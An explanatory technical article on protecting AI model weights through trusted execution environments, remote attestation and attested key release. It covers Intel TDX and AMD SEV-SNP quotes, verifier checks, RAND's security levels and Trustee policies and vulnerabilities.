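# Releasing AI model weights only to verified hardware: trusted execution environments and remote attestation

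## What problem does attested release of model weights solve?

Attested release of model weights lets an AI model run on a computer that the model's owner does not control, without giving a usable copy to whoever controls the computer. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them in readable form and knows the model's architecture (how the network is laid out) can run the model without its owner. The owner therefore sends the weights encrypted and holds back the decryption key until the computer provides evidence of what machine it is and what software it has loaded. The computer signs this evidence with a secret held in its own hardware.

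Weights are worth stealing because running a model costs much less than training one. The American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The study cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. A thief with the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief would still need the architecture, but RAND thought it might be possible to infer this from the structure of the weights. An owner also cannot undo a leak, and RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked.

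### Why ordinary encryption stops short

Encryption protects model weights stored on a disk or sent over a network, but not while the model is running. Running a trained model, called inference, means passing an input through the model's layers and combining it at each step with the weights, mostly by multiplication. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts the number of weights in the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion. The computation needs full access to their unencrypted values.

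On an ordinary computer, the administrator can read whatever the processor can read. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can inspect the memory of any program. The hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can inspect the memory of each. So if a model's owner sends a customer encrypted weights together with the key, the customer can obtain the unencrypted weights.

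Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, would in principle let a recipient's machine run a model without being able to read its weights. In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference, so the weights still have to be readable somewhere on that machine.

The practical task is to run the model where the recipient cannot read its weights, and to convince the owner remotely that the weights are protected in this way.

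### Who hides what from whom

An inference service usually involves three parties. The model owner built or adapted the model and wants to keep its weights and architecture secret from the other two. The data owner, normally the end user, wants to keep the inputs and answers private. The service provider, or platform operator, supplies the machines and wants to assure the others that it cannot read their secrets. One organisation can have two of these roles. A hospital that runs a licensed model on its own servers is both data owner and platform operator, so only the model needs to be hidden from the servers' administrator.

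The recipient of the weights may be a cloud provider that hosts the model for the owner's customers, a smaller "edge" provider that does the same close to the user to cut delay, or a customer that wants the model in its own data centre. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had these cases in mind. An outside evaluator, or a government body that wants to run the model on its own premises, raises the same problem and some others.

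These recipients differ in what they could do to the machine. A cloud provider has physical custody of it but is seldom the party that most wants the weights. A customer with its own data centre is the party the weights' owner wants to keep out, yet it controls the building and has as much time as it wants to take a server apart. A government may have the resources of the most capable attackers that RAND considered. Evaluators pose a different problem because some will want to fine-tune the model or study its internal workings. Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude these uses from their design, and RAND warned that popular software for debugging and interpretability research gives its users full access to the weights.

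### The parts and the sequence

A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, is a part of a computer that the recipient cannot look into because the hardware isolates it from everything else, including the operating system and the administrator. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the usual mechanism. An encryption engine encrypts data before it goes into memory and decrypts it only when the computation needs it. The hardware also disables debugging functions inside the TEE, which would otherwise let the operator pause the program and read its state. A TEE that is a whole virtual machine with its own operating system is called a confidential VM. Intel sells this feature as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP.

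Isolation alone does little to protect a remote owner, because the recipient could run an ordinary server and claim that it was a TEE. So the hardware also measures the firmware, software or configuration that the machine loads as it starts. Each measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes. The hardware then signs the measurements with its attestation key, a private key that a chain of certificates links to the chip maker. The signed statement is the attestation evidence, which vendors also call a quote or a report.

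A verifier checks the evidence against the certificates and the measurements the owner expects. A key release service holds the weight-decryption key and releases it only if the verifier's result satisfies the owner's policy. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a short companion to the white paper, assigns both jobs to a single "keyserver" and notes that the decision about which environments to trust is ultimately made there.

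The whole sequence runs as follows.

1. The owner encrypts the weights and places the key with the key release service.
2. The owner ships the encrypted file by any convenient route, ordinary cloud storage included.
3. The recipient starts a TEE containing an agreed program, the loader. The hardware measures the loader and signs the evidence, and the TEE sends this to the verifier.
4. If the evidence satisfies the policy, the key release service encrypts the key so that only this TEE can open it, and sends it over.
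5. The loader decrypts the weights inside the TEE, accepts prompts and returns answers.

A key built into the loader would not be secure, because the recipient has the loader's files and could extract the key by taking the program apart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore treat the loader as public. All three parties can read its source code, and it contains nothing specific to one model, so the same loader can serve many. The weights stay confidential because the key is sent only after attestation succeeds.

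The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. It includes the chip and its firmware, the loader, any operating system inside the TEE, the verifier and the key release service. A serious flaw in any one of these can expose the weights, so designers try to keep the TCB small. Existing software runs in a confidential VM with little change, but the VM adds a full operating system to the TCB.

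### What the protection is supposed to withstand

Confidential computing is the industry's name for protecting data in use with attested TEEs. In its usual threat model, the attacker controls everything outside the TEE: the host's operating system, the hypervisor, the network and the storage. A dishonest provider and an honest one that has been hacked count as the same attacker. Every other party to the service counts as an attacker too, because each party assumes the others would read its secrets if they could. The attacker may also keep the encrypted weights indefinitely and wait for a key to leak or for someone to break the cipher.

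The goal within this model is to reduce the platform operator's access until an attack is no longer economically or logically viable, which is more modest than the word "trusted" suggests. Pattern Labs and Anthropic take this goal from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body. Whether an attack is economically viable depends on its cost relative to the value of what it would obtain. An attack that nobody would mount for one company's customer records could be worthwhile for weights that took tens of millions of dollars to train.

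The threat model excludes availability, because whoever runs the machine can switch it off and no enclave can prevent that. This is mostly acceptable to a weight owner, since switching off the machine doesn't expose the weights.

The other standard exclusion, physical attacks, is more serious. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) observe in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that commercial threat models leave out attacks by someone who can open the server and attach equipment to it. An owner who deploys to a cloud can try to fill the gap by trusting the provider's guards and locked doors. Anthropic said in June 2025 that, for its own system, it would rely on its compute providers to secure the building and the hypervisor until the features for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) were well established. An owner who ships weights to a customer's data centre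 cannot rely on physical security in this way, since the guards there work for the customer.

### RAND's security levels

How much of this matters depends on who might try to steal the weights. The common yardstick is the five security levels that RAND proposed in 2024, each defined by the attacker a system should be able to stop. SL1 covers amateurs, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. SL2 applies industry best practice against opportunistic attackers but does not cover insiders. A system at SL3 can likely thwart criminal syndicates and insiders. A system at SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, meaning operations they can carry out more than a hundred times a year. For SL5, RAND says only that one could "plausibly" claim the system would thwart most of the few operations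 to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND added that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024.

These levels are based on expert judgment rather than measurement, and the experts disagreed most about the highest ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights, although in mid-2024 RAND still described it as nascent and not ready for production.

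RAND set three requirements for using TEEs at SL4, which also apply at SL5. The TEE must include protection against physical attack. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and never leave it. The TEE may run only signed code that the owner has specified and audited beforehand, and that code may output only the model's responses.

RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not protect against physical attack, and in March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues still listed this weakness among the gaps between commercial accelerators and SL5 requirements.

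The second requirement is stricter than the five-step sequence above, in which a separate service holds the key and sends it to the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that at SL4 and SL5 the key release service would in effect have to run inside the same TEE as the model. They admit that this is hard to engineer, because some enclaves have no permanent storage for a key. Most deployments that release a key from outside the TEE therefore don't meet SL4 if the requirement is read literally, even when every signature is valid.

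For SL5, RAND went further and offered owners a choice between a completely isolated network and a new kind of device modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses secret keys without giving them out. The new device would hold the weights and allow inference and limited fine-tuning, but have no way to output the weights. RAND expected every production deployment, including those on customers' premises, to need such devices, but knew of none that existed.

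The framework leaves room for sending weights to outsiders mainly through that expectation. RAND wrote its levels for AI companies guarding their own systems, and the SL4 measures include a clear policy that third parties never get access to the weights. An owner who wants to release weights to someone else at that level has to argue that a machine in the recipient's hands can hold them without giving the recipient access, and that argument depends on how secure the TEE is.

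Later documents extend the 2024 levels. Thiergart and colleagues wrote a preliminary draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The standard assumes an attack comparable to a thousand experts working for years with up to a billion dollars. It requires accelerators that can attest to their identity and firmware and block the host computer's access, but it also requires the weights to stay on an air-gapped network inside the owner's hardened facilities. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models and considers them feasible with proven technology if the operator accepts fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access.

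RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the five-level scheme to the know-how behind AI systems. This know-how is held in documents, code and people's memories, and some of it can reach a rival through a short conversation. Weights are easier to guard in one respect, because they form a single digital object that an owner can encrypt with one key.

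## How does a remote machine prove what it is running?

The key release service has to decide whether to send a decryption key to a machine that the weights' owner cannot inspect. It relies on remote attestation, in which one computer gives another believable evidence about its own hardware and software. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines the roles in this procedure for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's technical standards body. In one of its examples, which is similar to releasing weights, a manufacturer uses attestation to keep a machine-learning model secret from the customers who own the devices it runs on.

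The *attester* is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The *verifier* compares the evidence with a policy and issues a result. The *relying party*, which for weights is the key release service, acts on that result. The *endorser*, normally the chip maker, vouches that the hardware can produce sound evidence, usually by certifying the key that signs the evidence. Someone also has to supply *reference values*, the measurements that count as acceptable. The weights' owner can work these out for a loader it has audited.

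A machine can have its evidence checked in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to a verifier and gets a result back. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier first, receives a signed result, and shows this to any relying party that accepts the verifier's signature. A relying party that accepts passports may never see the hardware's own evidence, so it has to trust whoever runs the verifier. An owner can avoid this by running the verifier and the key release service as one system, as in Anthropic's keyserver design.

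### An Intel quote from start to finish

Suppose a recipient starts the loader in a confidential VM on a server with Intel TDX. The TDX module, Intel software isolated from the hypervisor, takes the first measurement. As the hypervisor builds the VM, the module hashes the VM's initial contents, mainly the virtual firmware (the small program that boots the VM). It stores the hash in a register called MRTD, for "measurement of trust domain" (Intel's name for a confidential VM). MRTD does not change once the VM starts.

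Whatever loads later goes into four runtime measurement registers, RTMR[0] to RTMR[3]. By convention, the virtual firmware uses the first two for its own configuration and for the operating system's kernel, and the operating system and applications use the other two. Software can't write a value of its choice into an RTMR. It can only extend the register:

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ hash of the new component)

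SHA-384 is a standard hash function, and ‖ joins two strings of bytes end to end. Because each new value depends on the old one, a program can add to the record but cannot erase an earlier entry. The firmware records the kernel's hash before starting the kernel, so a malicious kernel cannot remove its own hash from the record. Each stage measures the next one before starting it, which Birkholz and colleagues call layered attestation. However, if the firmware at the bottom layer records false hashes, nothing recorded by the layers above it is reliable.

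To attest, the VM requests a report from the TDX module and supplies 64 bytes of its choice, called the report data. The module and the processor fill in the rest: MRTD, the RTMRs, the VM's attributes (such as whether debugging is on), version numbers, and a measurement of the TDX module itself (Intel, 2023). The processor then adds a message authentication code, a checksum that only the holder of a secret key can compute or check. This key stays inside the processor, so only an enclave on the same machine can check the report.

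The server runs a *quoting enclave* to convert the report into something the owner can check. This enclave is a small Intel program protected by SGX, an older Intel technology that isolates a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. It checks the code on the report and signs the report with its attestation key. The signed report is the quote.

The quoting enclave generates the attestation key on the server and keeps the private half secret, so a remote verifier has no reason to trust the key yet. A second Intel enclave certifies it. It confirms that the quoting enclave runs on the same platform, then signs a hash of the attestation key's public half with the provisioning certification key (PCK). The PCK is unique to the processor or platform, and Intel issues a certificate for it that chains to Intel's root certificate. The verifier can therefore start from the root certificate,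 which it already holds, and check the PCK, then the attestation key, then the measurements in the quote.

The processor derives a different PCK for each TCB level, Intel's term for the combined versions of the firmware and other security-critical components. A valid signature shows that the server's real level is at least as high as the one on the certificate, so a recipient can't make a server with old firmware look up to date by attaching a newer certificate.

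### How AMD and Amazon differ

AMD's chain is shorter because one component, the AMD Secure Processor, both measures the VM and signs the report. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, describes it as a small separate processor with its own firmware, on the same piece of silicon as the main processor. As the hypervisor loads the VM one memory page at a time, the secure processor updates a launch measurement by hashing the previous value together with the page's contents, address, type and access permissions. Loading the same pages in a different order gives a different measurement.

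SEV-SNP reports have no counterpart to Intel's runtime registers. The launch measurement covers only what the hypervisor loaded at the start, not what the VM later reads from disk or downloads. In the simplest setup, it covers only the virtual firmware. To cover more, the host can place hashes of the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's start-up options in the firmware image before launch, and the firmware checks each component against its hash. The measured kernel can then check a disk block by block against a known hash.

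The signing key is the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK). The secure processor derives it from the current firmware versions and secrets that AMD fused into the chip during manufacture. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key for each processor family, and the intermediate key certifies the VCEK. This scheme depends on the fused secrets staying in the chip, and researchers have shown that they do not always. Cloud providers that prefer not to reveal which chip produced a report can instead use the VLEK, a key that AMD issues to them.

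AMD's secure processor can also stop the wrong software before it runs. The VM's owner can sign an identity block, a short statement of the expected measurement, and give it to the host. If the real measurement differs, the processor aborts the launch. Without an identity block, the wrong image runs until a verifier notices the mismatch.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a simpler arrangement called Nitro Enclaves. Its evidence is a single signed document with one chain of certificates that ends at AWS's root, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs. The verifier only has to check the signature and compare the measurements.

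The drawback of Nitro is that AWS is both the endorser and the operator of the machine, and its own hypervisor creates and isolates the enclave. Nitro can therefore hide weights from an AWS customer, but an owner who wants to hide them from AWS has to trust AWS's own signature. According to the Ritual employee, Nitro does not help against an AWS insider with physical access. A recipient also cannot use Nitro on its own servers, since only AWS can issue the evidence.

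### What the verifier checks

For an Intel quote, a careful verifier makes these checks in order:

1. **Certificate chain.** The verifier follows the signatures from the quote back to Intel's root and checks the quoting enclave's own measurement.
2. **Revocation and TCB status.** It looks for the certificates on Intel's revocation lists and compares the server's component versions with Intel's current list.
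3. **Debug mode.** It confirms that every debug flag is zero.
4. **Measurements.** It compares MRTD and the RTMRs with the reference values.
5. **Freshness.** It confirms that the report data includes a random number, the nonce, that it has just sent to the VM.
6. **Public key.** It confirms that the report data also covers the public key to which the key release service will encrypt.

Intel's verification library makes only the first two checks. Whoever runs the verifier must check the contents of the quote, because only that party knows which software it wants the machine to run. An AMD verifier follows much the same order but sets its own minimum firmware version.

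The first two checks depend on information from outside the quote. Asad and colleagues advise keeping a fixed copy of the chip maker's root certificate, because a verifier that downloads the root each time could receive a fake one from someone who controls the network. Old revocation lists are also a risk, because they omit keys revoked after they were issued. Intel numbers each edition of its list, so a verifier without a trustworthy clock can still require a recent one.

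For the fourth check, the owner must know the expected measurements in advance. It builds the image itself and computes the hash, and the recipient's copy must match byte for byte. A timestamp that the compiler writes into a file is enough to break the match. Anyone who wants to confirm that a published program corresponds to a measurement therefore needs a reproducible build, one that produces the same bytes each time.

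The nonce stops a recipient from recording a good quote today and replaying it next month after changing the software. It shows that the hardware signed the quote after the verifier chose the nonce. The measurements may be much older, because the machine took most of them when it booted. Timestamps could serve the same purpose as the nonce, but many TEEs lack a trusted clock.

The sixth check protects the key on its way back. The recipient's administrator carries the messages between the VM and the owner. If the quote didn't cover a public key, the administrator could forward a perfectly genuine quote with a public key of their own beside it, and the key release service would encrypt the weight-decryption key to the administrator. So the VM generates a key pair, keeps the private half inside, and commits to the public half in the report data. The nonce and the public key together may not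 fit into 64 bytes, but a hash of both does:

report data = SHA-512(nonce ‖ public key)

The verifier knows the nonce and has received the public key, so it can compute the same hash and compare.

### Three quotes and three decisions

Suppose an owner's policy requires debug mode to be off and all measurements to match exactly. The policy accepts firmware that Intel lists as current, as well as outdated firmware if the server has every security fix that Intel released at least 60 days ago. Three servers request the key.

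| Check | Matching server | Server with old firmware | Server in debug mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain and signatures | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Intel's TCB status | OK | OUT_OF_DATE, with fixes only up to 14 months ago | OK |
| Debug flags | All zero | All zero | One is set |
| MRTD and RTMRs | Match | Match | Match |
| Nonce and public key | Match | Match | Match |
| Decision | Release the key | Refuse until the recipient updates | Refuse |

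All three quotes have valid signatures from genuine Intel hardware, so a verifier that checked only signatures would send the key to all of these servers.

The verifier has to decide whether to accept the old firmware. Intel's result means that the quote is authentic but the server lacks published fixes. Intel allows for a grace period because an operator with many servers may not be able to patch them all before Intel announces a new TCB level. A verifier can also check whether the server has the fix for a particular flaw by comparing the date of the server's TCB level with the date of Intel's advisory. The owner of the weights has good reason to be strict, because sending the key to an unsafe server may expose the weights permanently, while refusing a safe one causes some downtime. In the example, the recipient can update the firmware and try again.

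Debug mode is easier to miss. The third server booted the right software, so its measurements match. Intel's library still returns OK because it does not check the debug flags, which are in a separate field. But with debugging on, the server's operator could read the key and then the weights. Intel advises against giving production secrets to a VM with any debug flag set. The recipient has to launch a new VM with debugging off and attest again.

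### When the cloud provider's own code is inside

In the example, the owner knows what software each reference value stands for, but in a public cloud the owner often does not. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025) examined five confidential-computing products from Microsoft Azure, AWS and Google Cloud, four of them kinds of confidential VM and one a container service. It used the usual threat model, in which the customer need not trust the provider. None of the five products let a customer verify everything in the TCB, because they put the provider's own code or services back into it.

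Azure's confidential VMs on AMD hardware had the most layers. Microsoft placed a program called a paravisor between the customer's operating system and the hardware. The paravisor requested an AMD report once, at boot, and stored it in a virtual TPM, a software imitation of the security chip that records a computer's start-up. The customer could read the stored report but could not add a nonce to it, so the hardware report failed the freshness check. The paravisor and the firmware were also closed source, so customers could not rebuild the code that had been measured.

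Microsoft also offers its own verifier, which runs in an SGX enclave. The verifier can attest to itself, but customers can compare its measurement only with a value that Microsoft supplies. A key release service that accepts the verifier's signed results is using the passport model, with Microsoft as the issuer.

AWS did better on firmware. It publishes the source code of the firmware for its AMD-based VMs, so customers can rebuild the firmware and reproduce its measurement. (Eisoldt and colleagues left out Nitro because Amazon is both hardware vendor and provider there.) But the measurement covers only the firmware, so the owner cannot use it to check the loader. An AWS tool also modifies the customer's operating-system image before launch, and the customer cannot export the modified image to examine it.

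Google's AMD-based VMs had the same gap, and their firmware was also closed-source. Its Intel-based VMs were the only product in the study whose measurements could identify a particular customer's VM, because the RTMRs also cover the operating system. However, Google's closed-source firmware fills in those registers.

According to the Ritual employee's post, Microsoft has since published the paravisor's source code, but outsiders cannot confirm that Azure runs the published code. Google publishes its firmware as a binary and signs the measurements, but does not publish the source code. On Azure's newer Intel-based VMs, MRTD measures Microsoft's paravisor, and the customer's own boot measurements come from a virtual TPM that the paravisor manages.

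Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that, strictly speaking, products like these defeat their own purpose. This criticism applies in full when the provider is the recipient of the weights, or when the owner fears a government that can compel the provider to cooperate. In both cases the owner needs to keep out the provider, which wrote some of the code inside the TEE. The criticism is too strong for some other releases. If the recipient rents a VM from Google, the owner mainly wants to keep out the recipient, and Google, a third party with a reputation to lose, controls the firmware. Eisoldt and colleagues themselves note that companies pooling data in a cloud often treat the provider as neutral.

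On a recipient's own servers, the weights' owner can specify everything in the VM, starting with the firmware, and withhold the key if any measurement differs. But the recipient physically controls the machine, and the quote contains no information about that.

### What a valid quote leaves open

A quote that passes all six checks shows that a chip with a key certified by Intel signed it, that the platform's firmware was at an accepted version, and that the VM started with the expected software and debugging off. It also ties a public key to that VM and shows that the hardware signed the quote after the verifier sent its nonce. These conclusions hold only if the signing keys are still secret and the firmware works correctly.

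A quote does not establish that the software is secure. A measurement identifies a program, and a program with a backdoor has a measurement like any other. Asad and colleagues point out that the launch measurement also does not reflect changes after launch. If an attacker takes over the loader by sending it a malicious input, the measurement stays the same, and the VM can keep producing valid reports. A quote also does not rule out side channels, which leak information through timing or memory-access patterns.

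Attestation also does not show where the machine is or who has custody of it. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that checks laptops before letting them onto its network. A manufacturer's endorsement shows that a laptop is genuine and in good order, but the company wants to admit only laptops it owns, so it also needs information about the individual device. The same problem arises with servers. The Ritual employee writes that anyone can download Google's published firmware, boot it on a TDX machine in a basement, and obtain a quote that looks exactly like one from a Google data centre.

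## How is the decryption key released?

Once a quote has passed the six checks, the verifier has a public key whose private half exists only inside the VM that produced the quote. The key release service uses this public key to send the VM the secret that decrypts the weights.

Owners normally use two keys, an arrangement called envelope encryption. A *data key* encrypts the weights. A *key-encryption key* encrypts ("wraps") the data key and stays inside the key release service. The owner can store the wrapped data key beside the encrypted weights, because only the service can unwrap it. The owner can also replace the key-encryption key without re-encrypting the weights, by wrapping the data key again with the new key.

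A well-built key service never outputs the key-encryption key and offers only a few operations, such as "decrypt". Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that access to the weights then depends on the service's permission, not on knowing a key. This is true only until the service first releases the data key, because the VM that receives it then has a copy.

### One terabyte of weights and a 32-byte key

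Suppose a model has one trillion weights of one byte each, or 1 TB. The owner encrypts them with AES-256-GCM, a standard cipher that hides data and detects any change to it. The cipher takes a 32-byte key and a nonce, a number that the owner must never use twice with the same key.

AES-GCM can encrypt only a limited amount of data under one nonce. It combines the nonce with a 32-bit counter to generate a stream of random-looking bytes, 16 for each counter value, and mixes this stream with the data. The standard leaves 2³² − 2 counter values for data, so the limit is:

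(2³² − 2) × 16 bytes = 68,719,476,704 bytes, or about 68.7 GB

After 68.7 GB, the counter would repeat, and the cipher would hide two parts of the model with the same bytes. An attacker could then compare the two encrypted parts and learn something about both. The owner must therefore split a 1 TB file into at least 15 pieces, each with its own nonce.

Smaller pieces are more practical, because the loader can't confirm that a piece is intact until it has processed all of it. Splitting a terabyte into 1 GB pieces gives 1,000 pieces, each with a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte authentication tag, which add 28 kB in total. The owner should also bind each piece to its position and to the model version, or the recipient's host could reorder pieces or mix two versions encrypted under the same key. The owner can do this by including the position and version as "authenticated data", which AES-GCM protects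 from changes but doesn't encrypt.

All the pieces can share one data key, so the service releases a 32-byte secret, about 31 billion times smaller than the model. The encrypted file can therefore be sent by any route, even on a disk in the post. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) proposes packaging the file as an encrypted container image, since companies already use container images to distribute cloud software.

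Once the weights are encrypted, their security depends on how the data key is released. Stealing unencrypted weights means moving a terabyte out of a building, which the owner might notice. But a thief who already has the encrypted file needs only the data key, which is 64 characters long and can be written on a slip of paper.

### The release, message by message

In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the VM and the key service first set up an encrypted connection. The release steps below add the freshness check from the previous section to that design.

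1. **Request.** The VM contacts the key release service and names the model it wants to load. The service opens a session.
2. **Challenge.** The service sends a fresh random nonce.
3. **Temporary key pair.** The VM generates a key pair in its protected memory. It puts a hash of the nonce and the public key into the report data and obtains a quote.
4. **Evidence.** The VM sends the quote, the public key and the wrapped data key.
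5. **Decision.** The verifier checks the quote, and the service applies the owner's policy. If either fails, the service refuses and leaves the data key wrapped.
6. **Release.** The service unwraps the data key, encrypts it to the VM's public key and sends it.
7. **Use.** The VM decrypts the data key with its private key, then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

The key pair should be temporary. If the VM erases the private key after use, someone who later breaks into the machine can't use it to decrypt a recorded copy of the service's reply.

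The key service must also keep sessions separate. *Integration of Remote Attestation with Key Negotiation and Key Distribution mechanisms* (Xia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an unfinished draft for the IETF, proposes a general pattern for attested key release and gives encrypted model weights as an example. The verifier's result includes a session identifier, and the key service may use the result only for that session. This stops an attacker from combining one session's approval with another session's request.

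An owner with a single server can release the key without a separate key service. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a system in which the owner checks the quote and sends the data key directly over TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, on a connection that ends inside the VM. The report data covers the VM's TLS public key, a 32-byte challenge, a 32-byte session identifier and the role of the party checking the quote. The role is included because the user who sends prompts checks the same VM separately, and a user's connection must not carry the owner's permissions.

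Li and colleagues tested the system on real TDX hardware with a small private add-on to a public model. They booted the VM once with a modified program and once with modified boot parameters. The VM failed the check both times, so the owner did not send the key. The modified program still reported its old name, but its measurements had changed. These two boots show that the check works as designed, but they don't test whether it would stop a determined attacker.

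### Trustee, an open implementation

Large deployments start and stop VMs at unpredictable times, so they need a service that makes these decisions automatically. The open-source project Confidential Containers, which runs ordinary cloud software inside confidential VMs, provides one called Trustee. Confidential Containers' *Attestation with Trustee* describes its three parts:

- The **key broker service** receives requests from VMs and releases secrets.
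- The **attestation service** is the verifier.
- The **reference value provider service** stores the measurements that the owner accepts.

Inside the VM, an attestation agent collects the evidence and a second program, the confidential data hub, receives the secret.

In Trustee, the VM makes three calls to the broker to obtain the secret, as Samuel Ortiz described in a 2024 presentation. The VM first calls `/auth` and receives a nonce. It then sends its evidence and public key to `/attest` and receives a signed token that records the verifier's findings. Finally, it presents the token to `/resource` and receives the secret.

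The broker replies to this last call by encrypting the secret with a symmetric key and encrypting that key to the VM's public key. If the secret is a model's data key, the VM has to decrypt the symmetric key and then the data key before it can start decrypting the weights.

A server for a large model has GPUs as well as a processor, and each produces its own evidence. The VM collects the GPU evidence first and puts a hash of it into the processor's report data. The host therefore can't remove a GPU's evidence or replace it with evidence from another machine.

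### A sample release policy

Trustee applies two policies that the owner can write. The *attestation policy* compares the evidence with the reference values and rates each device, with "affirming" as the best rating. The rules in the earlier three-server example belong in this policy. The *resource policy* uses these ratings to determine whether Trustee releases a particular secret.

A resource policy for the data key of a model called model-a could look like this, in the policy language that Trustee uses:

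```
package policy
import rego.v1

default allow = false

allow if {
    data.plugin == "resource"
    data["resource-path"] == ["acme", "weight-key", "model-a"]
    input["submods"]["cpu0"]["ear.status"] == "affirming"
    input["submods"]["cpu0"]["ear.veraison.annotated-evidence"]["tdx"]
    input["submods"]["gpu0"]["ear.status"] == "affirming"
}
```

The line that begins with `default` makes the broker refuse requests by default. The broker releases the key only if every condition in the block holds: the request is for a stored secret, the secret is model-a's data key, the processor's rating is "affirming", the processor uses Intel TDX, and the GPU's rating is also "affirming". A server with eight GPUs needs a condition for each GPU, because Trustee rates every device separately.

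The default resource policy, which applies if the owner doesn't write one, is far too loose for weights. According to Confidential Containers, it allows every request whose evidence comes from a real TEE and "makes no guarantees about the TCB". A server with outdated firmware or the wrong software could therefore receive the key. As NVIDIA's guide *Attestation* says, Trustee denies requests without valid TEE evidence by default, but a recipient who wants to steal weights may well own a genuine TEE.

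The sample policy may also have a gap. Confidential Containers runs an application as a container, a package of software that the VM loads after it boots. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026), which presents a competing system, claims that Confidential Containers measures the guest operating system but not the contents of the container image. If so, the recipient could start a different container inside a correctly measured VM and have it request the key.

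Confidential Containers partly solves this problem. The owner can write an agent policy, which limits what the host can ask the VM to do, and the hardware evidence includes a hash of this policy. The resource policy can then refuse any VM that has a different agent policy. For weights, the owner should require this check and use an agent policy that permits only the approved loader.

A strict policy can also leave the owner with nowhere to run the model. Li and colleagues wanted to accept only servers that Intel rated up to date, but Intel rated their cloud provider's platform out of date. They changed the experimental policy to accept that rating and kept the other checks. An owner who rents machines will face the same choice whenever the provider is slow to update its firmware.

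### Flaws in the release software

Trustee has had two flaws that could have compromised the key's release even if the hardware worked correctly. OSV's *CVE-2025-61779* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reports that versions before 0.15.0 did not check who was changing the attestation policy, so any client that could reach the service could rewrite it. An attacker could have made the verifier rate an unsafe machine "affirming", and a resource policy like the sample would then have released the key. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 8.7 out of 10.

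*CVE-2024-51997* describes a flaw in the token that carries the verifier's findings. The token included the public key for checking its own signature, so an attacker who intercepted it could change the findings, substitute their own public key and re-sign the token, and the broker would accept it. Version 0.8.2 fixed this.

The usual installation has a similar weakness. According to NVIDIA, the installation file for version 0.21.0 still downloads whichever software images are labeled "latest", so an owner who has reviewed 0.21.0 may run different software. NVIDIA provides exact fingerprints that the owner can substitute for the label. An owner who requires exact measurements from the recipient's machine should also require them from the service that holds the key.

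### Where to put the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three locations for the key service.

| Location | Advantage | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service, in the owner's account | Built-in support for checking enclaves | An administrator, or someone who has stolen the account, edits the policy |
| A host that the owner runs | The cloud account cannot change the release policy | The owner's software checks evidence wrongly or protects its keys poorly |
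| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves the TEE | A restart can destroy the key |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example of the first failure. An attacker takes over a model owner's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage and the key that protects them, and adds their own account to the key's policy. AWS's service then decrypts for the attacker as it would for any authorised user. No TEE is involved, so attestation offers no protection against this attack or against a dishonest provider, who could do the same.

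If the owner runs the service on their own host, releasing the key no longer depends on a cloud account. The owner has to secure a connection over an outside network and write or configure the code that checks evidence, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a challenging task with potential security pitfalls. They also say this location eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy, which seems too strong. Trustee has an administrator key that can change both policies, and one of its standard installations generates this key and saves it as a file on the same machine. Someone who copies the file can edit the policy as the AWS attacker did.

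The key's security also depends on where the release service stores it. Trustee keeps its secrets in ordinary files unless the owner connects something else, such as a hardware security module. Even with a module, Trustee uses it only for storage and reads the secret out in usable form for each release, so the data key passes through the broker's memory. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a stack that is open source except for the key vault, where it calls for a hardware-backed product.

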